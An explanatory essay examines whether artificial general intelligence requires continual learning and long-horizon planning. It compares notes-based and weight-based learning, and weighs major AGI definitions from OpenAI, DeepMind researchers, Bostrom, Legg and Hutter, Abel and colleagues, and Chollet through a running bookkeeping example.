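# Does artificial general intelligence require continual learning and long-horizon planning?

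## What do AGI, continual learning and long-horizon planning mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of a person's cognitive abilities. It is a lower bar than superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly every cognitive domain. People define AGI differently beyond that, and they disagree in particular about whether it requires continual learning and long-horizon planning. Continual learning is getting better through use, as an employee does over the first months in a job. Long-horizon planning is working toward a goal that lies weeks or months away. Researchers often name continual learning first when they list what is missing on the path to AGI, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, but others doubt that a system needs it at all. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, and some is about what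 machines can do. Separating the two requires some knowledge of how today's systems work.

### Training, release and replacement

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a huge network of simple connected units that takes in text and produces more text. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful responses. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its weights.

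Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training, when the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model on chosen examples or rewards it for good outputs. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Many arguments about whether "AI learns" depend on whether "AI" means the model or the system.

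A model's weights stop changing when it is released. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the standard lifecycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Users can correct the model during deployment, but their corrections don't change its weights. The developer may collect those corrections, train a new version on them, test it and replace the old version, but that is a separate step. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the interval between such updates as weeks to months.

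Some companies update their models much more often. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day, Lawfare reports, and at that pace replacing a model is little different from teaching it. Even so, Lawfare knew of no lab that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. Researchers are trying to build one. In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a scheduled "sleep" phase in which a model goes offline and moves what it learned in use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal, in *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, treats this as a research method that may or may not ship.

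### What a model keeps

During a session the model works from its context window, which is all the text and other input it can take into account at one time. If it is shown three invoices with the right account codes, it will often code the fourth correctly, even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as adapting to a new task from a few demonstrations in the prompt, "without any parameter updates" (the parameters here are the weights).

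Context windows have grown a lot. According to Transformer, several models can hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. When the window fills up, the model can summarize the session so far and continue from the summary, which *Prosaic Continual Learning* calls compaction.

By default, a model carries nothing over from one session to the next. Andrew Lampinen notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that if you explain something to a model today and start a new conversation tomorrow, it won't remember the explanation unless it wrote notes for itself. Most chat products now have some version of these notes. They are a form of external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context window. The publication *Transformer* compares this arrangement to the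 film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

Suppose a company uses a fixed model, meaning one whose weights do not change while it is in use, to keep its accounts for a year. Each working day, the software opens a new session and loads a notes file into the context window. The model does the day's work and edits the file before the session closes. The file is empty at the start of January. By June it records that one supplier bills in two currencies, that the finance director prefers to split travel costs by project, and that the model once booked a customer's deposit as revenue.

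This set-up is not unusual. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, in a very similar one. The model updates a persistent scratchpad at each turn, and the scratchpad is inserted at the start of the next step. Does a system like this learn?

### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), proposes that an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, that is, while people are using it. The essays treat this as more or less a yes-or-no matter, whereas being an *effective* continual learner is a matter of degree. An effective continual learner updates constantly and gains useful knowledge and skills with high sample efficiency, meaning it learns a lot from a given amount of experience. It also avoids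 catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of existing abilities as it learns.

The test leaves open where the update lands. Subramani and colleagues list five places, and the accounts example has a use for each of them:

- The weights. The developer could retrain the model every night on the company's ledgers. In the example nobody does.
- The context window, which fills up over the day and empties when the session closes.
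- External memory, here the notes file.
- The harness, which is the software around the model that manages its context, memory and tools (many researchers say "scaffold"). After the mistake with the deposit, the model or a human colleague might add a step that checks every large receipt twice.
- Tools. In March the model might write a small program that matches bank statements to invoices, and use it from then on.

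*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) finds that storing information takes fewer resources and the result is easier to interpret as you move from the weights to external memory and then to the context window, but recall becomes less stable and maximum capacity falls. Anyone at the company can open the notes file and delete a wrong line, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably make the equivalent change to a set of weights.

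The bookkeeper is a continual learner by this test, because it changes during use and the changes last from one month to the next. Subramani and colleagues likewise count the text files in which coding agents store insights as early forms of continual learning, though they think current models are very weak at it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the opposite answer about the same product. Under the heading "This Is Not RAG or Memory", it reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the model's weights. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents into the context window.) By this definition, a chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking it up, not learning continually. Transformer takes the same view, saying that a model that stores chats in a database still cannot really learn from its mistakes. At the other extreme, *Panini* (2026) counts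 even in-context learning as "non-parametric continual learning", without requiring a lasting file.

A bit of notation makes the disagreement precise. Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compare very different methods by writing all of them in one form:

θₖ = Uₖ(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

Here Dₖ is the new experience at stage k, θ is whatever the learner carries from one stage to the next, and U is the rule that updates θ. U can be any rule, including one that changes weights, edits a prompt, writes to external memory or does nothing. Under this broad definition, the bookkeeper's θ includes the notes file and grows all year. Under the narrow definition, θ is only the weights, so it is the same in December as it was in January.

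Both sides have their facts right. The narrow definition suits a safety evaluator, who tested one set of weights and wants to know whether users are still talking to the same one. The broad definition suits an employer, who wants to know whether the accounts are in better shape than in January. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what is supposed to learn. In the example, the system, meaning the model together with its notes and harness, learns, but the model itself does not.

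Companies already sell products based on this difference. *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (Tech.eu, 2026) profiles a start-up that claims the models firms use never learn from the firm and, like new employees, need repeated guidance. Its product continuously learns a firm's workflows and uses what it learns to improve prompts before they reach the model. The start-up has a commercial interest in this claim, but its product is a fair example of a system that can learn even though the model inside it doesn't.

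A model's weights can also change without the change lasting. One method that Harrington and colleagues test adjusts some of the weights for each input and resets them before the next. In a preprint of November 2026, which The Rio Times covers in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, and its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The result has had no peer review, and the newspaper found no independent replication. If lasting change is the test, a model with a text file counts as learning continually and these weight-changing systems do not. A claim about continual learning is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies both where the change happens and how long it lasts.

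### Planning and autonomy

Long-horizon planning means choosing steps toward a goal that takes days, weeks or longer to reach, and revising those steps as things go wrong. A job that lasts a long time may not require it. For example, a year of bookkeeping could consist of about 250 one-day jobs, each starting with the morning's invoices and ending with a reconciled bank statement. A system could do each job well without planning beyond that day.

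The year will usually include longer jobs too. If the company wants to change its accounting software before the auditors arrive, somebody has to decide in spring which records to clean up first, leave some slack for the summer, and reschedule the work when the vendor is late. A model that does this is planning over a long horizon. It also needs the notes file to do it, because a plan that exists only in the context window is lost when the session closes. A fixed model therefore keeps its plan and what it has learned in the same file, which is one reason people tend to discuss the two abilities together. But a system can have one without the other. It might learn a great deal about suppliers and never plan beyond the day, or follow a sensible twelve-month plan without learning anything.

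The similar-sounding term "time horizon" means the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model reliably finishes in forty minutes a job that would take an accountant two days, the task's length is two days. Time horizon measures how big a job the model can handle, and only indirectly how far ahead it plans.

Autonomy is a separate property, which means acting without waiting for a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, lists "independently executing multiday projects" among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do, though that judgement may already be out of date. In that phrase, "independently" refers to autonomy and "multiday" refers to the horizon. If the bookkeeper wrote an excellent plan for the software change when asked, then did nothing until somebody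 typed another message, that would be planning without autonomy. A ten-line script that pays all approved invoices at midnight acts without prompting but does no planning. Whether a session opens by itself each morning depends on a setting in the harness, so it is weak evidence about what the model can do.

### Two senses of "requires"

A requirement can hold by definition or only in practice. A chartered accountant must belong to a chartered body, however good their bookkeeping, because membership is part of what the title means. Accountants also once needed to be good at arithmetic because nobody could do the work otherwise, but calculators and spreadsheets mostly removed that need.

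"AGI requires continual learning" can be a claim about how AGI is defined or about what a system needs in practice. Some definitions, which can be called ability definitions, list the cognitive abilities that a system must have, and learning or memory may be on the list. Performance definitions specify only what the system must be able to accomplish. Reading a definition is enough to tell whether it requires learning. Whether a system needs learning in practice is an empirical question, which can be tested by checking whether a system with fixed weights can do the work that the definition names.

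Lampinen writes that, in practice, continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. He points out that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model may still reach new insights in that field. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a related argument from people who are optimistic about the labs' current approach. Employers often say that new staff are not net productive for their first six months, which makes learning on the job look indispensable. But if six months of work could fit into the context window, the model might learn the job there without any change to its weights.

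Patel defines continual learning as updates to the weights, so he describes this as a future in which continual learning proves unnecessary. Subramani and colleagues also count effective learning within a very long context, though they consider it a weaker form than lasting changes to the weights. They could agree with Patel on every fact about the system and still conclude that continual learning had arrived, and so disagree with him about whether it was needed.

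Bookkeeping alone would not make the bookkeeper AGI, because AGI implies breadth. But suppose the same fixed model, given an empty notes file each time, could do most other office jobs just as well. A performance definition that required this much would count it as AGI even though its weights are fixed. An ability definition that requires learning would count it only if keeping notes is a form of learning, which is where the narrow and broad definitions disagree.

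Much depends on that supposition. By December the notes file might run to thousands of lines, some contradicting others, and there might be a new tax rule to apply. The practical test is whether the model then makes fewer mistakes than it did in January, and about as few as a person who has done the same job for a year. If it fails that test, and retraining its weights on the year's work would close the gap but better notes would not, then the job in practice requires learning in the weights, and so does AGI under any definition that includes the job.

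## Do definitions based on results require a system to keep learning?

The best-known performance definitions of AGI never mention a model's weights, but they may still require learning, depending on which tasks they include. If a system must be able to become good at an unfamiliar job, the definition requires some kind of learning, whether or not any weights change.

### Outperforming people at work

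OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition does not mention learning. When OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he still promised AGI that benefits all of humanity but did not define the term.

The Charter's wording may still imply learning, because the humans in its comparison have mostly been doing their jobs for a while. An accountant with five years at a firm knows bookkeeping, tax law and spreadsheets, and a developer can train a model on all of that before release. But the accountant also knows that the finance director likes travel costs split by project. A model can't learn that in pre-training, because the information exists only inside the firm.

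The answer depends on how much economically valuable work a system must learn on the job to do better than people. If the share is 30%, a system that learned nothing on the job could still outperform humans at the other 70%, which is "most". If the share is 60%, it could not outperform them at most of the work. The Charter therefore doesn't require learning by definition, but may well require it in practice.

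The words "highly autonomous" make it more likely that the definition in OpenAI's Charter requires a system to keep what it learns. People can make up for a chatbot's poor memory by explaining the same things every day, but a system that works mostly without people has to retain that information itself. Storing it in a notes file would satisfy the wording, because the Charter refers to "systems" rather than models.

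### Learning as one of the tasks

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approve of the Charter's focus on what a system can do, but object that its definition leaves out abilities with no clear market price, such as artistic creativity, and that a system must be deployed before it can produce economic value. Their framework, which Google DeepMind presented as "Levels of AGI", rates a system's performance against people who already have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The framework also separates narrow systems from general ones. They think "Competent AGI", meaning competence at most cognitive tasks, is the closest match to what many earlier writers had in mind.

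They describe a general system as one that can do a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, and another of their examples is knowing when to ask for help. Their description therefore includes learning, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, interprets the framework the same way.

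This is consistent with the framework's first principle, which is to define AGI by capabilities and not by processes, because learning is itself a capability. An examiner can pick a skill the system lacks, let it study or practise, and then check whether it has acquired the skill. The result doesn't depend on whether the system changed its weights, wrote notes or worked from examples in its context window.

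Morris and colleagues include learning because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. They call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality". But they leave open whether any tasks, such as metacognitive ones, are compulsory for a given level. They also don't set the share of tasks a system must master, which they expect to be very high but probably below 100%. That might allow a system to qualify if it can do nearly everything except learn.

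The stricter reading fits the paper better, because the paper argues that generality requires learning. It also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. People can typically learn new skills, so a system that can't would not qualify.

However, they set no condition on how long a skill must last. A model that reads the rules of an invented card game, plays it well and forgets it when the session ends has arguably learned a new skill. The paper's ratings support this reading. It counts the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as general systems at the lowest level, "Emerging", although these were fixed models. Either learning within a session was enough, or the paper did not require systems at that level to learn new skills.

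Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to "AI as an Agent". They think that more capable systems make more autonomy possible, but that people may choose not to use it. A highly capable system that only answered questions could therefore be AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

*Defining AI Agents* also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying systems as just narrow or general and propose five levels of generality instead. On a scale like that, poor learning could reduce a system's generality without eliminating it. A follow-up to the DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts from a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, which brings it closer to a definition based on abilities.

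### An intellect, however built

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open how such an intellect works. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

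The definition doesn't exclude a model with fixed weights, but "practically every field" includes scientific research, which builds on its own results. A system that lost each month's findings would struggle to outdo a good laboratory over a decade. It could write its findings down and reread them, as scientists do. So the definition seems to require in practice that a system keep its findings, but not that it store them in its weights.

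Bostrom doesn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This rules out one possible substitute for learning on the job, in which a lab collects its model's mistakes every month and trains a replacement. The lab and its models together are learning, but the lab is a company, so the model has to be smarter than the best human brains by itself, between updates.

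He does discuss learning later in the paper as a way of building such a machine, which might learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. But this describes how to reach superintelligence and isn't part of the definition, so a machine that finished all its learning before anybody used it could still qualify.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

Some people think existing models already meet a performance definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that these models had achieved the key property, generality. Morris and colleagues answered that generality isn't enough if the system is often wrong.

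In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) put more weight on performance. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth across fields and depth within them, but not perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either.

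Their evidence comes in three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California, where all four authors work. The lowest tier is the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. This tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors say that leading models meet the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require discoveries that hardly any human makes.

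They also answer critics who think language models lack something that intelligence requires. They concede that the models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers only when asked. They think such a system would still be intelligent. They also concede that models need far more data than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to get good is just as good as one who took a single year. On hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently, they reply that humans have false memories too. That comparison addresses whether memories are accurate, but not whether a system can form new ones.

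The oracle reply has some force against the demand for autonomy. Will Conner, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks the reply is much too hasty, because general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in novel situations and adapting in pursuit of them. But even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't remove the need for learning. An oracle that stopped taking in information last spring can't determine whether a supplier who appeared in June is reliable unless someone gives it the information. If the same question comes up in August, the oracle must have retained that information or someone must supply it again.

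The chess reply works because the rules of chess stay the same and a master does all the studying before the match, so how long the studying took doesn't affect how well they play. In many jobs, people have to learn during the task, so how fast they learn affects how well they do it. If the tax authority changes a rule in July and returns are due in October, a bookkeeper who needs a year to absorb the change will get the October return wrong, however good they eventually become.

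Elisa Freschi raises a different objection on the same page, that the huge gap in data between infants and models shows they learn in different ways. She may be right, but a performance definition is based on results, such as whether a tax return is correct, regardless of how the system learned to produce them.

The phrase "almost all cognitive tasks" also raises a problem. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that the authors define AGI by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric when critics bring up a human ability that models lack, such as motor control. Learning a new job raises the same problem, because it is a cognitive task that most adults have done and so belongs among those tasks.

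Chen and colleagues could reply that a system only has to do "almost" all tasks. Whether that helps depends on how we count tasks. If "learning a new job" is one task among thousands, a system can fail it and still do almost all of them. If learning to be a paralegal, learning to run a warehouse and learning to manage a particular laboratory are separate tasks, the same weakness causes thousands of failures. Neither way of counting is obviously correct, and the choice matters more because AI's abilities are uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the *Nature* piece, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

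The tiers of evidence don't settle the question, because an olympiad problem comes with nearly everything the solver needs and takes only hours. A commenter who works on computer vision says, under the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, that the models' real failings tend not to show up in exams with one question and one answer. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the definition itself, arguing that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of it. They also dispute the facts, saying that current models lack persistent goals and struggle with long-horizon reasoning.

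The best defence of the *Nature* argument may be a comparison with amnesia. David Duffy, also at Daily Nous, likens a model's failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and he doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. That seems right about people, since someone who can't form new memories may still reason very well. But they would have great difficulty in most new jobs, so they wouldn't meet a definition that requires being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that other humans can. If Chen and colleagues mean the kind of intelligence this person has, learning isn't required, but then their starting definition is too strict for their purpose.

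### Can a system that never changes behave like a learner?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the definition for another reason. He writes at Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table, with a suitable output stored for every possible input, could in principle handle any task done through a keyboard. Nobody would call the table intelligent, he argues, so intelligence can't consist of producing the right outputs. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, similarly objects that the definition can't separate intelligence from mimicry. He takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

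This is a serious objection to performance definitions as accounts of what intelligence is. It matters less if the aim is to predict AI's effects on the world, since a look-up table that did everyone's job would still leave them unemployed. Morris and colleagues separate whether a machine can think from what it can do, and regard the second as easier to measure and more important for judging impacts.

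The table also shows how much learning a performance definition can possibly demand. In the notation introduced earlier, a learner's answer to a question x depends on x and on its current state θ. But θ is itself the product of the starting state and all the experience D so far, so for a given starting state and fixed update rules the answer can be written as:

answer = F(D₁, D₂, …, Dₖ, x)

F never changes, so a table could store it, with a separate entry for every possible history. If the history includes July's tax change, the entry for the October return follows the new rule. Otherwise, it follows the old one. From outside, the table seems to have learned, although none of its entries has changed. A definition based only on results therefore can't require the weights to change.

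But the table has to receive the history. If it receives only the question x, it must give the same answer before and after the rule changes, and one of those answers will be wrong. Something has to preserve the relevant history, such as the weights, a file or a very long input.

Such a table is also impossible to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token message can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, while the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin rightly considers the table's size irrelevant to his conceptual argument, but it matters a great deal for what systems need in practice. Nobody can write down the right response to every possible history, so a useful system has to work out responses to histories that its developer never anticipated.

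### Tasks that nobody can prepare for

A performance definition requires learning if its task list includes tasks that nobody can prepare for. How much learning it requires depends on when the missing information arrives. If a client attaches a new tax rule to the request, the model only has to read and apply it, and doesn't need to retain it after the session. But if the information arrives gradually, as when a supplier's habits become clear over six months, the system has to retain what it learns from one session to the next.

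Some of what a system needs to know may never be written down. Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, says that law professors find language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to training on written decisions, which leave out reasons that often settle a case. Developers can't train a model on reasons nobody recorded, so the model would have to learn them from experience unless people started writing them down.

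However, a developer who can't predict next year's tax rules can still train a model to read them. Good general training leaves less to learn later, and if nearly everything new about a job resembles what the model already knows, a fixed model with a decent record of the past might be enough. How far training can replace later learning is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition. Definitions based on results also don't specify how long the test lasts, and a system could pass every one-day test of office work and still fail at a job that takes a year. Definitions based on abilities avoid some of this uncertainty by explicitly including learning or memory.

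| Definition | Operative words | Does it require learning? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not by definition. In practice, yes if most such work depends on knowledge available only on the job. |
| AGI, Morris and colleagues | "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills" | Learning is on the task list, though the authors leave open whether it is compulsory. They don't require it to last or to change weights. |
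| Superintelligence, Bostrom | "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" | Left open. Keeping new findings is probably necessary in practice, in some form. |
| General intelligence, Chen and colleagues | "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" | The authors dismiss slow learning as an objection, but their words cover learning a new job unless "almost" exempts it. |

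## Which definitions make learning part of general intelligence?

Definitions that include learning differ in what they require. Some require a system to pick up new skills quickly, and others require it to retain those skills over time. A fixed model could pick up skills quickly but fail to retain them. The best-known mathematical definition has no explicit learning requirement, although a system that couldn't learn would score badly on it.

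### Success in unfamiliar environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one idea, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. They then turned the idea into a formula, which adds up a score over every environment μ in a set E:

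Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one, and so is a job.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
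- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

None of these terms stands for learning, but learners have a large advantage because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter use the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%. A player who always guesses one then earns 18 cents a round on average,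 while a player who counts the results soon starts guessing two and earns 81 cents.

Universal intelligence therefore requires learning in practice but not by definition. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities like learning and planning, and they allow that other capacities, including some that people lack, could produce it. The formula ranks agents but sets no minimum score for AGI. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it does well in only one environment.

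The definition of the agent matters most for fixed models. The agent π is a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next action (or a probability for each possible action). For the player who counts, the function is "guess whichever number has come up most often so far". This rule is the same on the first toss and the millionth, and the guesses change only because the history does. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, also keeps learning without ever changing its rule. Before each action, it considers every environment in E, works out how likely each one is given everything that has happened, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

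A language model with fixed weights is also an unchanging function from what it has read to what it does next. However, π has access to the entire history, while a real model can use only what fits in its context window. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an environment rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down". An agent that can't relate its current action to its previous one misses this simple pattern, while one that looks one step further back can exploit it. So the formula gives a higher score to agents with access to the past, wherever they keep it.

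The formula faces serious objections as a measure. No program can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight. The choice of weights affects how much learning raises an agent's score. If nearly all the weight fell on a few environments that the developer knew in advance, an agent could score well without learning.

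### When an agent counts as still learning

If every agent is a fixed function, it isn't obvious what separates the agents that learn from those that don't. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. They define an agent much as Legg and Hutter do, but they judge whether it is learning relative to a chosen set of base behaviours, which they call a basis. Learning means switching between members of the basis in response to experience. In symbols:

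λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

Here h is the history so far, λ is the agent, and σ is a rule that picks a member of the basis for each history. The agent always acts as the currently selected member would. It is a continual learner relative to that basis if it never reaches a point after which it will act like one particular member whatever happens next.

The coin game shows that whether a player counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. If the basis consists of three players that always guess zero, one and two respectively, the player who counts results can be described as switching between them. Even after a thousand rounds, a long enough run of a different number would make it switch again, so it is a continual learner. If the basis also includes a fourth player, which guesses whichever number has come up most often, the counting player matches it from the first round and never needs to switch.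 The counting player is then no longer a continual learner, although its guesses are the same as before.

Whether the bookkeeper with the notes file is a continual learner also depends on the choice of basis. If each member of the basis is one setting of the weights, the bookkeeper has permanently settled on one member and is not a continual learner. If each member is the model with one version of the notes, the bookkeeper switches members whenever the notes change its behaviour, and it is a continual learner if it never stops switching. The narrow and broad definitions of continual learning differ in the same way.

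Abel and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't make their definition empty. They suspect that any definition of continual learning needs an arbitrary point of reference. They also think designers have little freedom to choose a basis in practice, because once they have chosen a neural network, the settings of its weights are a natural basis. This is a good answer for an engineer building a network. It is less helpful in a dispute about AGI, because people disagree about whether to judge the network or the whole system, and so about which basis is natural.

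Abel and colleagues also define a continual learning *problem* as one where all the best agents keep learning forever. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. At each step there is a 0.1% chance that the layout changes without warning. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring. One version kept updating its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually reduced the rate to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

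But every base behaviour in this example chooses its action from the current observation alone. A fixed strategy that also used recent observations could notice that a wall had moved and act accordingly. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from a special case, every continual learning problem has some other choice of basis under which it no longer counts as a continual learning problem. So the experiment shows that an agent in a changing world has to respond to change. Whether it needs new weights to do so depends on how well it can use a record of the past with its existing weights.

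Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that several standard ideas in reinforcement learning work against continual learning, including the focus on optimal policies and the use of expected total reward to judge an agent. Legg and Hutter's V is an expected total reward and AIXI is an optimal policy, so the criticism seems to apply to universal intelligence too.

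### A world too big to learn in advance

In Abel and colleagues' framework, never-ending learning helps only if the base behaviours are limited, for example by memory or computing power. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think agents are nearly always limited like this. Their big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many problems the environment is far larger than the agent, so the agent can't store the best action for every situation it might meet. It does better if it keeps adapting to the part of the world it is in.

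This would be true even if the world never changed. Suppose a traveller has a phrasebook with room for 100 phrases and will visit ten countries, needing a different 100 phrases in each. A phrasebook printed before the trip can cover only a tenth of the 1,000 phrases. If the traveller can erase and rewrite the pages at each border, the same book covers nearly all of them, even though none of the languages has changed.

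Training data leaves out a lot of what people learn at work. If Javed and Sutton are right, even a developer who knew the preferences of every finance director couldn't fit them all into one model along with everything else it might need.

The hypothesis is about what agents need in practice, and how far it applies to AGI depends on how big the agent is. Large models already hold far more facts than any person, so they may need to learn less on the job than people do. An agent could also adapt to each new environment without changing its weights, if it has external memory that uses few resources and can find the right information in it. The hypothesis therefore supports the need for adaptation, but leaves open whether that adaptation has to happen in the weights or can happen in external memory.

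### Learning speed as intelligence itself

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since children learn quickly but can't do much yet. They think the answer depends on whether a system must handle a task immediately, after some practice, or eventually. Immediate success depends mostly on experience, while a lot of trial and error may be enough for a system to succeed eventually.

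François Chollet, an AI researcher, is on the child's side. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given three things: its priors, which are what it had built in at the start; its experience; and how difficult it was to generalise from these to the new tasks. As a rough picture, rather than Chollet's own formula:

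intelligence ≈ skill gained on unfamiliar tasks ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose one system has trained on ten million tax returns and another on twenty, and both now complete 95% of returns correctly. By Chollet's definition, the second is far more intelligent because it reached the same skill with much less data. If the first can't learn to fill in any new kind of form, its skill at tax returns doesn't count as intelligence. In Chollet's words, "skill is merely the output of the process of intelligence". He excludes stored skill because a developer who has unlimited data, or who builds in unlimited answers, can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks without making it able to generalise.

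Chollet's definition differs most clearly from universal intelligence on the giant look-up table discussed earlier. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be highly intelligent, because they judge a system only by how well it works. For Chollet, it would have close to no intelligence, because it consists entirely of priors and has never acquired a skill.

Chollet's definition requires learning more directly than any other major definition, but it doesn't require the weights to change. In his ARC-AGI puzzles, which apply the definition, the solver sees a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern and must produce the next case. A model with fixed weights can in principle solve them by in-context learning. The definition also doesn't set how long a skill must last, although a system that forgets everything overnight is less efficient because it will need the same examples again the next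 day.

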